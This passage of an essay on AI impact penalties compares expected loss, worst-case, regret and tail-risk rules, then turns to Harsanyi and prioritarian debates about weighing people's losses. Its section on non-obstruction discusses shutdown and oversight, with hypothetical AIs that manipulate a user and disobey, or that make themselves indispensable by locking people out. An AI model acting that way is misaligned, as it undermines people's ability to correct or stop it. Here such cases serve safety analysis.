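If the probabilities are right and the robot makes many choices of this kind, averaging gives the lowest total loss in the long run. The expected losses also change smoothly as evidence changes the probabilities. If p is the probability that Ana wants to sell, Plan G has an expected loss of 1 + 9p and Plan H has 3 + p. The robot therefore switches to Plan H when p rises above 0.25, and adding "sell it" to the list of possible goals is not enough by itself to make it switch.

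An average may seem to give too little weight to ruinous losses. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addresses this in a footnote, where it justifies using expected utility by assuming that the utility function already includes any aversion to risk. If a loss of 10 is more than ten times as bad for Ana as a loss of 1, then 10 is the wrong number to put in the table. Squaring the losses to reflect this gives averages of 5.95 for Plan G and 9.35 for Plan H, so G still scores better. Cubing them gives 50.95 and 28.85, so H scores better. A designer can therefore make the average as cautious as she likes, provided she can say how much worse larger losses are for Ana.

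Ana's choices are the natural evidence for that, but they are hard to interpret. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that existing risk-averse methods make the robot plan cautiously but don't model how people treat risk when they state their preferences. It models people's answers with cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people distort both the size of outcomes and their probabilities. If Ana's answers already exaggerate small dangers and the robot then adds its own caution, her caution is counted twice.

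The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and it guarantees that Ana never loses more than 4 points under Plan H. In exchange, she gives up 2 points in nineteen cases out of twenty. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes how such caution makes a robot avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and keeps a self-driving car from ever merging onto a busy highway.

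The rule is also very sensitive to which goals are listed. Suppose someone adds a third goal, with a probability of one in a million, under which Plan H loses 11 and Plan G loses nothing. The worst-case rule would then select Plan G. A designer who adopts this rule to avoid guessing at probabilities still has to guess at them when deciding which goals are too far-fetched to list.

### Regret and tail averages

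The regret of a plan, for a given goal, is how much more it loses than the best available plan for that goal. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Plan G has a regret of 6 if Ana wants to sell, and Plan H has a regret of 2 if she wants flowers, so this rule picks H, as the worst case does. The two rules part ways when one goal goes badly whatever the robot does:

| | Loss under goal 1 | Loss under goal 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
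|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan J | 1 | 10 | 10 | **1** |
| Plan K | 8 | 9 | **9** | 7 |

The worst-case rule picks Plan K, even though its loss on the flowers is 7 greater than Plan J's and its loss on the sale is only 1 smaller, and the sale is nearly hopeless under either plan. Minimax regret picks Plan J.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to problems in which the designer knows only upper and lower bounds on the rewards. They argue that it is a more intuitive measure than the worst case, because a plan scores badly under a reward function only if some other plan would have done better under that function. If a plan's largest regret is 2, no other plan can beat it by more than 2, whichever reward function is the true one.

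Regan and Boutilier mention that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested the criterion without endorsing it. Awkwardly, an option nobody will choose can change the result. Suppose the table above also had a Plan N, with a loss of 20 on the flowers and 0 on the sale. Its largest regret is 19, so the robot won't choose it. But because a loss of 0 on the sale is now possible, the largest regret of Plan J rises to 10 and that of Plan K to 9, and the robot switches from J to K.

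A newer argument for regret concerns training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that learns to search mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner does almost as well on average as one that looks for cheese. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rarer than the training's margin of error, training to maximise average performance can produce a mouse that wants the corner. Training that minimises the largest regret cannot produce such a mouse, because it keeps returning to whichever mazes the mouse handles worst. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than averaging, though they sometimes failed.

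The list in that work contains training situations rather than goals, but the arithmetic suggests that a robot that has learned to minimise an averaged penalty only approximately may ignore a goal with a weight of 0.05 altogether. The remedy is harder to apply here because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal in the rare mazes, and a designer who doesn't know what Ana wants has no such signal.

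Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst few percent of possibilities, where the designer chooses the percentage. It falls between the average and the worst case. Over the worst 5%, only the sale counts, so Plan G scores 10 and Plan H scores 4. Over the worst 20%, the sale makes up a quarter of the tail and the flowers the rest, and both plans score 3.25. With any wider tail, the rule picks Plan G. The percentage therefore acts as a multiplier on the probability of the bad goal, and a 20% tail raises that probability from 0.05 to an effective 0.25.

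Brown and colleagues blend this tail average with the ordinary average:

score = λ · (expected performance) + (1 − λ) · (average performance in the tail)

With a 5% tail, the blend picks Plan G when λ is above about 0.79. One test of the rule used a factory whose owner doesn't know how much damage she risks by letting a machine age. The damage is usually cheap but occasionally enormous, and replacing parts is expensive. Across 2,000 sampled guesses about the costs, using the plain average meant never replacing anything. Considering only the worst 1% meant always replacing parts in the oldest machines, and sometimes in machines at the two stages of ageing before that. Blends of the two did slightly worse on average but much better in the tail.

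In another of the paper's tests, a robot watches someone cross a grid on white squares and has to guess how bad the red squares are. With the plain average, the robot takes a shortcut through red. With a tail average of its own performance, it still crosses one red square, because the white squares might be bad too. With a tail average of its performance *relative to the demonstrator's*, it avoids red completely, because the demonstrator never stepped on it. An impact penalty also measures losses against a baseline, so a tail average inside one should behave more like this last version and be cautious about anything the baseline leaves untouched.

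The first version of the method solved a linear program, which restricts it to fairly small problems. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and actions. More recent work often applies tail averages to something else. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the tail covers bad luck in how events unfold. The learner knows the reward function only up to a set of candidates that fit the feedback so far, and it chooses among them optimistically, planning for the one that allows the best result. It then uses each attempt to form its next question to the human. This optimism is a sensible way to learn when mistakes do little harm, but in Ana's living room it would mean assuming that she doesn't mind scratches until she complains.

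### Non-obstruction

Turner, who introduced AUP, proposed a stricter test in 2020 called non-obstruction. Switching on the AI must leave the person no worse off for any goal in a chosen set S:

V_P(on, pol(P), π) ≥ V_P(off, pol(P), π) for every goal P in S

Here π is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and pol(P) is what the person would do if her goal were P. V_P is the resulting attainable value of P, with the AI on or off. In impact-penalty terms, the baseline is a world without the AI, and no goal in S may lose value relative to that baseline.

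Plans G and H both fail this test, so the robot has to leave the shelf alone. Turner's definition can allow a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 4, Plan H passes and Plan G fails. If the designer drops the sale from S and sets the tolerance at 1, Plan G passes and Plan H fails. The inequality doesn't use probabilities, but the designer does when she decides which goals belong in S. She can't include every possible goal, because any AI obstructs the goal that no AI ever be switched on.

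The result depends just as much on pol(P). If the designer assumes that Ana will go straight to the attic and fetch the crate, Plan H appears to do her very little harm. But if the real Ana doesn't know the house has an attic, she has lost her vase. A designer who overrates Ana's abilities will approve plans that only a better-informed person could recover from. Conversely, if Ana would manage badly without the AI, the baseline is so low that the robot can do real damage and still pass.

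Strict non-obstruction can stop the robot from being helpful. Suppose Ana plans to keep the vase on a sunny windowsill, which is perfect for flowers but will fade the glaze. The robot could suggest a shadier spot that is almost as good for flowers and much better for a later sale. If she is likely to follow the advice, strict non-obstruction forbids the suggestion because it would leave her slightly worse off for flowers. A tolerance of a few percent would allow it.

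Carey and Everitt studied the idea formally, in a model where a human can ask an AI to shut down. They pair each goal the human might have with how she would behave if she had it, because what she wants affects when she asks the AI to stop. A policy is non-obstructive if, for every pair, her expected utility is at least as high as if the AI had shut down.

They then prove that this is equivalent to two conditions. The AI must be obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when she asks. It must also ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, that is better for her than letting it continue. The equivalence holds for all changes of goal and behaviour that leave her as vigilant as before. Neither condition allows exceptions, because the set of goals is so wide that for any lapse, however unlikely, it includes a goal that makes the lapse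 arbitrarily bad.

An AI that correctly guesses what a bystander wants can still obstruct another of her possible goals. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, but it has worked out her values and shuts down exactly when it should. If she had simply wanted to be obeyed, her utility would be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down, so the chatbot obstructs that possible goal even though it serves her actual one.

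This result is attractive because it spares the designer from weighing a list of possible goals. If the robot stops whenever Ana objects, the designer doesn't have to know whether she wants flowers or money. But in Carey and Everitt's work, the human is the AI's overseer, and Ana is only a bystander. Unless the designer gives her some way to stop the robot, its obedience to its owner doesn't protect her vase.

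Carey and Everitt point out that an AI can pass their test by making itself indispensable. If the robot changes the lock on the front door so that only the robot can open it, shutting it down leaves Ana outside, and keeping it on is better for almost any goal she might have. They close this loophole by adding a condition called caution, which requires that people can always shut the agent down without ending up below a neutral level of utility. They suggest AUP and the future-task penalty as ways to encourage caution. An impact penalty would then limit how much the robot changes the fallback, while obedience and vigilance protect Ana's ability to use it.

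### When the probabilities are guesses

The best defence of Plan H is that the designer may have little basis for the figure of 0.05. Suppose she can say only that the probability of a sale is between 0.01 and 0.4. The expected loss is then between 1.09 and 4.6 for Plan G and between 3.01 and 3.4 for Plan H. If she wants the lowest worst-case expected loss, she picks H.

This defence is better than a plain appeal to the worst case because it doesn't support Plan H when she is confident that the probability is below 0.25. Plan G then has the lower expected loss at every value she takes seriously, even if she doesn't know the exact number. Her estimate of 0.05 would have to be too low by a factor of five before the error affected her choice.

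Someone who favours averaging can also average over her guesses about the probability. If 0.01 and 0.4 seem equally likely to her, the overall probability is 0.205, and Plan G wins, 2.845 to 3.205. The range alone is therefore not enough to justify caution unless she refuses to average over it or suspects that her estimates err in one particular direction.

The suspicion is sometimes reasonable, because people leave little evidence of goals they rarely act on. A robot that watches Ana to learn her goals will see her arrange flowers every week, but she would sell a vase only once. Its low estimate for the sale may reflect how seldom it could have seen such evidence. That is a reason to raise the probability of the sale, perhaps by a lot, but not a reason to adopt the worst-case rule.

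### Only one goal is real

Ana has only one of the two goals, so the loss of 10 matters only because it might happen to her. If she wants flowers, the robot has not sacrificed anyone who wanted to sell the vase. Fairness between the goals therefore gives no further reason to protect the unlikely one. A designer who thinks a wide range of choice is good for Ana in itself might still protect it. Otherwise, the designer can justify caution only by how bad the loss would be for Ana or by doubts about the probability.

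The robot can also ask her. If Ana gives a truthful answer, the robot picks Plan G for flowers and Plan H for a sale. How much that answer is worth depends on the rule:

| Rule | Best score without asking | Score after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.45 (Plan G) | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Worst case | 4 (Plan H) | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 4 (Plan H) | 4 | 0 |
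| Largest regret | 2 (Plan H) | 0 | 2 |

A robot that follows the worst-case rule has no reason to ask Ana what she wants. Plan H already limits the loss to 4, and if she says that she wants to sell, even the best plan has a loss of 4. So the robot carries the vase up to the attic without asking, even though her answer would probably have shown that this was unnecessary. The averaging robot asks if interrupting her adds less than 0.30 to the loss. The tail average does no better than the worst-case rule here, but minimax regret gives the robot a strong reason to ask.

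Regan and Boutilier found much the same pattern on a larger scale. Their program asked yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward was above some level. On small random problems with 50 unknown rewards, questions chosen using minimax regret led to a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because the program had asked only about rewards that could change the plan. After the first few questions, its plans even had better worst-case results than those of the worst-case methods, because it had asked better questions. In a simulated computing centre with 900 unknown rewards, it asked questions about 12% of the rewards, while a worst-case method asked questions about 68%.

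Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) applied this approach to side effects. Their robot has to turn off a switch in a room with carpets, boxes and doors. It sorts the room's features into those it may change, those it must not change and those whose status is unknown, and it leaves the unknown ones alone until the user says otherwise. This amounts to a worst-case rule for acting, since the robot goes around a carpet if there is any chance the user minds it getting dirty.

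Zhang and colleagues use regret to choose which questions the robot asks. The robot first finds the relevant unknown features, which are those its best plan would alter under some possible set of answers, so it never asks about a box that is on no useful route. It then picks the small group of questions whose maximum regret, measured against the best questions it could have asked, is lowest. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, this method's advantage over a greedy one was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with a user who had a fixed probability of allowing each change. It still chose better questions than the greedy method, except when the user was almost certain to refuse or to agree.

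The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has one safe plan and wants a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, start without one and try to minimize the average number of questions the robot must ask to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Suppose two routes lead to the switch. Both cross the hall carpet, which the user will allow the robot to dirty with probability 0.5, and each also requires opening a different door, which she will allow with probability 0.6. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Asking about the doors first takes 2.24, even though she is more likely to say yes to each door than to the carpet.

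This design uses probabilities only to choose the order of the questions, never to decide whether the robot may change something. If the probabilities are wrong, the user has to answer a few more questions, but no carpet gets dirty as a result. For a designer who distrusts her figure of 0.05, this is a more useful form of caution than Plan H, as long as there is time to ask and someone to answer.

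The robot has to ask the bystander whose goals are in question. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks its user, and if the user is not Ana, his permission to scratch the vase doesn't show what she wants. The robot may also be unable to ask bystanders who are out, asleep or strangers in the street. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that learn from a user's feedback which of their side effects matter, but feedback on a scratched vase comes too late to prevent the scratch.

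A designer also can't assume that a trained agent will ask questions. The robots in these experiments ask because their algorithms include a step for it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small language-model agents partly on examples of actions they should not take, then gave them ambiguous tasks in which they should have asked which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask instead of guessing. Earlier work that taught agents to ask used examples of clarifying conversations, so a designer who relies on an agent asking questions probably has to train it to do so directly.

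## Combining different bystanders: one rule for both levels, or a stricter one for people

When Ben is at home too, some of the losses on the robot's list are his. If the robot favours the likelier of Ana's possible goals and guesses wrong, she bears the loss, but nobody else gains at her expense. If it favours Ana over Ben, Ben bears a loss so that Ana can benefit. Many philosophers conclude that combining people calls for a stricter rule than combining one person's possible goals. The best-known arguments for using the same rule come from the economist John Harsanyi.

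### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, imagined an impartial observer who chooses between social arrangements with an equal chance of becoming any of the people in them. If she follows expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, she picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. Suppose she is equally likely to become Ana or Ben, and the robot can cause them losses of 0 and 8 (Plan A) or 5 and 5 (Plan B). She picks Plan A because her expected loss is 4, compared with 5 under Plan B. She treats becoming Ana and becoming Ben as two possible outcomes for one person, just as the flowers and the sale are two things that Ana might want, so the same rule covers both levels.

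The aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), doesn't need anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The preferences of whoever judges on behalf of the group obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone affected is indifferent between two prospects, so is the judge.

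It follows that the judge ranks prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. If she must also prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

A small example shows why the premises allow so few rules. Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 both to a plan that takes 1 point from Ana alone and to a plan that takes 1 point from Ben alone. By the second premise, a coin flip between these plans also scores 1. The flip gives each housemate an expected loss of 0.5, so each is indifferent between it and a plan that takes 0.5 from both for certain. By the third premise, the certain plan must also score 1. Adding the losses gives 1, but the worst-case rule and adding the squares of the losses both give 0.5. A designer who wants either of those two rules across people has to reject a premise, as the economist Peter Diamond did with the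 second one in 1967.

The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which everyone votes but some votes count for more. Equal weights would be easy to add as another premise, but Harsanyi thought this unnecessary because an observer with an equal chance of being anyone already weights everyone equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up utilities, a step that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted.

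The theorem adds up utilities that represent people's choices between gambles. Amartya Sen, among others, doubted that such numbers measure how well off anyone is, a long-running objection. The theorem therefore supports adding attainable values in a penalty only if they already reflect how each person feels about risk. It rules out squaring the losses merely because the designer disapproves of large ones.

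The philosopher Derek Parfit criticizes the observer argument directly in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012). He borrows a remark from John Rawls that utilitarianism is roughly self-interested rationality plus impartiality. An argument that starts from a self-interested choice and makes it impartial is therefore bound to end up close to utilitarianism, so it gives utilitarianism little support. Suppose Ben complains that he lost 8 points so that Ana could lose nothing. The designer could reply that Ben would have accepted this bet before he knew which housemate he was, but Ben never made a bet, and he was never going to be Ana.

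The theorem is harder to dismiss in this way, because nobody in it has to imagine being someone else. Its weak point is the third premise, that the judge must not care how the losses are distributed if each person's expected loss is the same under two plans. Her opponents dispute exactly this premise.

### When a pooled list does no harm

If Harsanyi is right, a designer can often do without a record of whose entries are whose. Let wᵢ be the weight of person i, pᵢⱼ the probability that goal j is her real one, and Lᵢⱼ her loss if it is. With an expectation over goals and a weighted sum over people, the penalty is

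Σᵢ wᵢ · Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · pᵢⱼ) · Lᵢⱼ

The right-hand side pools everyone's possible goals into one list. Each goal's weight is the person's weight times the goal's probability, and nothing else in the formula depends on whose goal it is.

As before, Plan G scratches Ana's vase and Plan H crates it up in the attic. Suppose Plan G also leaves the vase on Ben's desk, and Plan H leaves packing straw there. Ben certainly wants to use his desk, and the housemates have equal weights.

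| Entry | Weight | Loss under Plan G | Loss under Plan H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants flowers | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 1 | 3 |
| Ana wants to sell | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 10 | 4 |
| Ben wants his desk | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty | | **1.725** | 2.025 |

Working person by person gives the same penalties. Ana's expected losses are 1.45 and 3.05, and averaging them with Ben's 2 and 1 gives 1.725 and 2.025. The robot picks Plan G either way. If the designer had weighted the three entries equally, the penalties would have been 4.33 and 2.67, and the robot would have picked Plan H. So pooling leaves the penalties unchanged only with the product weights. It also requires measuring all the losses on one scale, but it needs no assumption about whether Ana's wishes are linked to Ben's, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

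The equivalence holds for one decision at a time. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want flowers or a sale, so the pooled weights are 0.25 for each of her possible goals and 0.5 for Ben's goal. The robot then learns that she would never sell. If it deletes that goal and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, Ana's share falls from a half to a third because the robot learned more about her, and Ben's rises to two thirds. The deleted weight should have gone to Ana's other goal, but the robot can only do this if it knows which goals are hers.

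Pooling also works with some rules that are more cautious than a plain sum. For example, the designer can square every loss on the list before weighting it, because the formula still treats each entry separately. With equal weights, Plan A's losses of 0 and 8 score 32 and Plan B's losses of 5 and 5 score 25, so the robot picks Plan B whether the entries belong to one person or two. If the designer instead squares each person's *expected* loss, the choice depends on whose entries they are. If both are Ana's, Plan A scores 16 and Plan B scores 25, so the robot picks Plan A. If one is Ben's, the scores are 32 and 25, so it picks Plan B. Squaring entry by entry applies one cautious rule at both levels, while squaring person by person is strict only between people. The philosophical dispute is largely about which of these a moral rule should resemble.

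### Turner's version for several principals

In 2021 Turner sketched an extension of AUP to an agent that serves several people, or principals, who have negotiated a compromise about what it should do. In his example, the agent can make tea or coffee, but carrying out the compromise usually means specialising in one drink and losing the ability to make the other. That may be acceptable for a single deal, but principals gain resources, change their minds and want to trade again. Multi-principal AUP (MP-AUP) gives the agent an incentive to remain able to serve each of them. In Turner's production game, the agent stays put until someone gives it a new reward function.

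Turner motivates this by comparing it with an agent that is unsure of its objective and expects to learn more. Such an agent maximises the expected value of the true reward, which has the same form as a weighted mixture of several principals' utilities. But he cautions that reward uncertainty "isn't obviously equivalent" to optimising a mixture of the kind Harsanyi's theorem recommends.

The difference appears when the agent can wait. Suppose that committing to a drink now is worth 1 to whoever wants that drink, and keeping both options open and brewing one later is worth 0.9. An agent that gives tea and coffee equal odds, and will soon learn which is wanted, expects 0.5 if it commits and 0.9 if it waits. An agent that serves one tea drinker and one coffee drinker with equal weights also gets 0.5 if it commits, but only 0.45 if it waits, because it can still satisfy only one of them. The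 uncertain agent therefore waits and the mixture agent commits, although both have the same two entries and the same weights. MP-AUP makes the mixture agent behave more like the uncertain one, on the grounds that the principals may renegotiate. If they never will, waiting only reduces the value of the drink.

Turner had spent less than twenty hours on the idea over a few weeks and named several gaps. The designer still has to specify each principal's objective. An agent that remains able to serve everyone is no help if nobody can correct it, and an agent that can make tea won't necessarily let another agent make it. Like AUP, MP-AUP measures the agent's own abilities, with an entry for what it could do for each principal. A bystander who isn't party to the negotiation, such as Ben, has no entry.

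### The separateness of persons

Ana may let a dentist hurt her today to avoid worse pain next year, because she is the one who benefits. If the dentist hurts her to spare Ben worse pain, she gets nothing in return. According to the separateness of persons objection, utilitarianism treats the second case like the first. David Gauthier made the objection in 1963, and Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick developed it.

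Compensation is only part of the argument, however. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, point out that someone who loses a gamble isn't compensated either, because the better outcome never happens. He can still sensibly weigh the possible gain against the possible loss, since both futures are his. This part of the argument matters most for impact penalties, because if the real Ana wants to sell, nothing compensates her for the robot having protected the flowers.

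*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) contains the sharpest form of the argument. It argues against the priority view, or prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off. In the first case, a person will soon develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, with equal chances. She can have only one of two treatments, each of which helps with only one of the impairments, and she must take it before anyone knows which she needs. She is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that a well-meaning stranger could reasonably share her indifference if he considers her fate in isolation from everyone else's. In the second case, half of a large group will develop the slight impairment and half the severe one, and everyone must receive the same treatment.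 They hold that the stranger should now choose the treatment for the severe impairment, and they cite survey evidence that other people agree. A prioritarian would choose the treatment for the severe impairment in both cases.

A second set of cases is for readers who would favour the severe impairment even for one person. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey give a numerical version. Albert and Bob are ten-year-olds with poor eyesight, each at a utility of 0.8, where 1 is perfect sight. A stranger can leave things to chance or intervene to keep both boys at 0.8. The possible loss is 0.15 here, but it can be any amount up to 0.2.

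| If the stranger doesn't intervene | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Albert bears the risk and may gain* | | | |
| Albert | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Bob | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| *Albert bears the risk and Bob may gain* | | | |
| Albert | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Bob | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.900 |

If Albert may gain, the stranger can tell him afterwards that he did the best he could for him with the information he had. If only Bob may gain, the stranger can offer Albert only the much weaker justification that he exposed him to the risk for Bob's sake, even though Albert was going to be worse off than Bob however the coin fell. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey therefore conclude that there must be some size of loss for which leaving things to chance is acceptable in the upper half of the table but not in the lower half.

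Several familiar rules can't produce this shift. The expected total is 1.625 in both halves. Inequality is also the same, since in each half one boy has 1 and the other 0.8 on heads, and one has 0.8 and the other 0.65 on tails. Giving extra weight to low utilities changes both halves equally. This is because both halves contain the same four utilities, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.65. Anyone who thinks the halves differ morally needs to know which boy has each utility.

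Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey describe two ways to use that information. One is to count inequality in people's prospects as well as in outcomes. The gap between the boys' expected utilities is 0.025 in the upper half and 0.175 in the lower half, so the second gamble is less fair. The other is the Competing Claims View. On this view, someone has a claim only if his interests are at stake. His claim is stronger the more he stands to gain, and the worse off he is compared with the people whose interests conflict with his. In the upper half only Albert has a claim, and a good gamble satisfies it. In the lower half his claim to be spared the risk competes with Bob's claim to a chance of better sight. Albert would be worse off than Bob whatever happened, which strengthens his claim, but the size and likelihood of Bob's gain and Albert's loss also count.

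The argument shows at most that the largest acceptable loss is smaller when someone else gets the benefit, which is not enough to justify maximin. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit 1997) discusses Nagel's example of a family with two children, in which moving to the suburb raises the first child's welfare from 20 to 25 and lowers that of the second, who is much worse off, from 10 to 9. Maximin would keep the family in the city even if the first child stood to gain 500. A designer can respect the separateness of persons with a much milder rule, such as squaring each person's expected loss. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey leave open how to add up claims when many people are involved.

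### Prioritarian replies

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, doesn't accept that there is a shift to explain. He doesn't find it counterintuitive to give the single patient the treatment for the severe impairment, despite her indifference, because it could save her from spending her life in bed. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys about the group, but at that point in their argument they have none about the single patient.

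Porter also thinks the objection is misnamed. If separateness meant that only a person's own gains could make up for her losses, no policy that harmed anybody would be permissible, which is far too strict. A more plausible reading is that nobody should bear an *unjustified* sacrifice for others, and prioritarians have an account of which sacrifices are unjustified. So if their single rule is wrong, it is wrong in the one-person case, where they decline to gamble for somebody's own good, and the objection is then that they ignore the unity of the individual.

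Porter answers this charge with the example of a convict, Emma, who deserves ten years in prison. A judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate release. He could truthfully tell her that he risked the longer sentence to give her a chance of freedom, but a believer in deserved punishment would ignore that justification. Likewise, someone who thinks that justice protects people from bad outcomes can ignore the fact that a gamble was for the victim's own good. But on most accounts punishment, unlike a benefit, isn't meant to serve the interests of the person who receives it, which weakens the comparison. Porter acknowledges this difficulty and cites Hegel, who thought that punishment honours the criminal, but few designers will want to base a penalty on that theory.

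Parfit's reply is harder to answer. In one of his cases, Tom and Ted are strangers. One is very badly off and the other very well off, but nobody knows which is which. The first act raises the badly off person from 10 to 20, and the second raises the well off person from 80 to 91. Each man's expected level is 50 under the first act and 50.5 under the second. Parfit says that we should do the first, and reports that Otsuka agrees. If we remove Ted from the case, so that Tom alone is equally likely to be badly off or well off, nothing changes from Tom's point of view. If he turns out to be badly off and we chose the second act, he has the same complaint, and we have the same excuse, that his prospects were slightly better. If that excuse fails when Ted is there, it is hard to see why it should succeed without him.

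A defender of competing claims can reply that somebody else received the benefit Tom missed in the first version, while nobody did in the second. Parfit doesn't think this difference changes what Tom can complain about. But it does seem to matter, because with Ted present the second act is certain to favour the better off of two people. The disagreement here is about whether a person's complaint concerns what happened to them or how they fared compared with someone else.

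The two camps also disagree less about what to do when other people are considered. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider Tom in isolation. If everyone else is considered too, a badly off Tom is worse off than most people, and Parfit reports that Otsuka and Voorhoeve might then agree to help him in the worse case and object only to the prioritarian's explanation. A penalty usually covers only the bystanders whom the robot might affect, so it leaves out everyone else. A designer who lists only Ana has made the simplifying assumption under which the two camps disagree most.

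Parfit compares the theories using a case without any inequality. In one imaginary hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer one minute. The second contains slightly more agony in total, yet the first seems clearly worse. Everyone within each hell is equally badly off, so a concern for equality can't explain the difference, but giving extra weight to large individual losses can. The same reasoning is a reason against using a plain sum in any penalty that covers a whole city, because a billion trivial delays could outweigh fifteen ruined lives.

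He doesn't, in the end, defend a single rule applied entry by entry. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey describe his position as giving extra weight both to people whose outcomes are low and to people whose expected levels are low. His example of two patients, Jack and Jill, shows the effect the second weight can have. Both are 40, and one treatment would let both live to 70. Another would let Jack live to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack to 70 and Jill to 90, with equal chances. It lowers Jack's expected lifespan from 70 to 65 and raises Jill's to 80. If Jack alone faced an even chance of 60 or 90, his expected lifespan would rise to 75. A rule that gives priority to low expectations therefore provides an extra reason to refuse the gamble when the gain would go to Jill. To apply such a rule, the designer must keep each person's entries together.

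Later writers haven't settled the matter. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, accept that there is a shift and explain it by autonomy. In their version of Nagel's example, one child has an even chance of being disabled. Her welfare would be 40 in the city if she is disabled and 50 if she isn't, and 20 or 90 respectively in the country. A stranger who chooses the country may be choosing what she would choose for herself, which is a reason to depart from priority here. With two children, one disabled and one not, there is no single person whose choice the stranger can defer to. A prioritarian who values autonomy as well as welfare can therefore accept both verdicts.

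Otsuka and Voorhoeve had tried to block this reply by making the child too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens respond that without preferences, the figures of 20 and 90 make sense only if welfare consists of a list of things that are good for everyone regardless of what they want. Many prioritarians don't believe that, so the objection doesn't apply to them. They also note that David McCarthy accepts the objection to prioritarianism but draws the opposite conclusion, that utilitarianism is right and there should be no shift.

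Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, shows that prioritarianism can favour acts that increase inequality, reduce total well-being and worsen everyone's prospects at the same time. A variation on Parfit's figures illustrates this. Suppose Tom and Ted will both be at 10 or both be at 91, with equal chances. An act would instead put them at 20 and 18 in the bad case, and at 80 each in the good case. This lowers both men's expected levels and creates a small inequality, but a prioritarian who gives strong enough priority to the badly off would still favour it. O'Brien (2026) continues the dispute in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, using a case discovered by Otsuka himself that prioritarians seem able to explain and egalitarians don't.

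### What people do when they divide gains and losses

Much here depends on intuitions about one person and several. In 2016, Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues tested whether people use one rule for both. *Economics of the community mechanism* reports that participants divided payoffs among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves. People who favoured the worst-off recipient tended to choose the lottery with the best minimum payoff, and those who favoured the largest total preferred riskier lotteries with higher returns. Even people who didn't maximise the lowest payoff paid attention to it in both tasks. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region associated with taking another perspective, tracked the worst outcome in both.

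The experiment seems to be good evidence for a common rule, but participants were significantly more likely to follow maximin when they divided payoffs than when they gambled, as Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) note in their commentary, *From risk to fairness*. They suggest that the difference might come from the moral stakes of deciding for other people, or from uncertainty about how others would experience a bad outcome. They also point out that maximin cost the group fairly little in these choices. Participants might have dropped it if helping the worst-off person slightly had cost everyone else a great deal.

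A follow-up experiment helps to separate deciding for someone else from deciding between people. Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues (2018), in *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, had 60 participants make 36 choices between lotteries for themselves and 36 for one anonymous stranger. Each lottery had three equally likely payoffs. They fitted every participant's choices to the formula

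U = α · (lowest payoff) + (1 − α) · (expected payoff)

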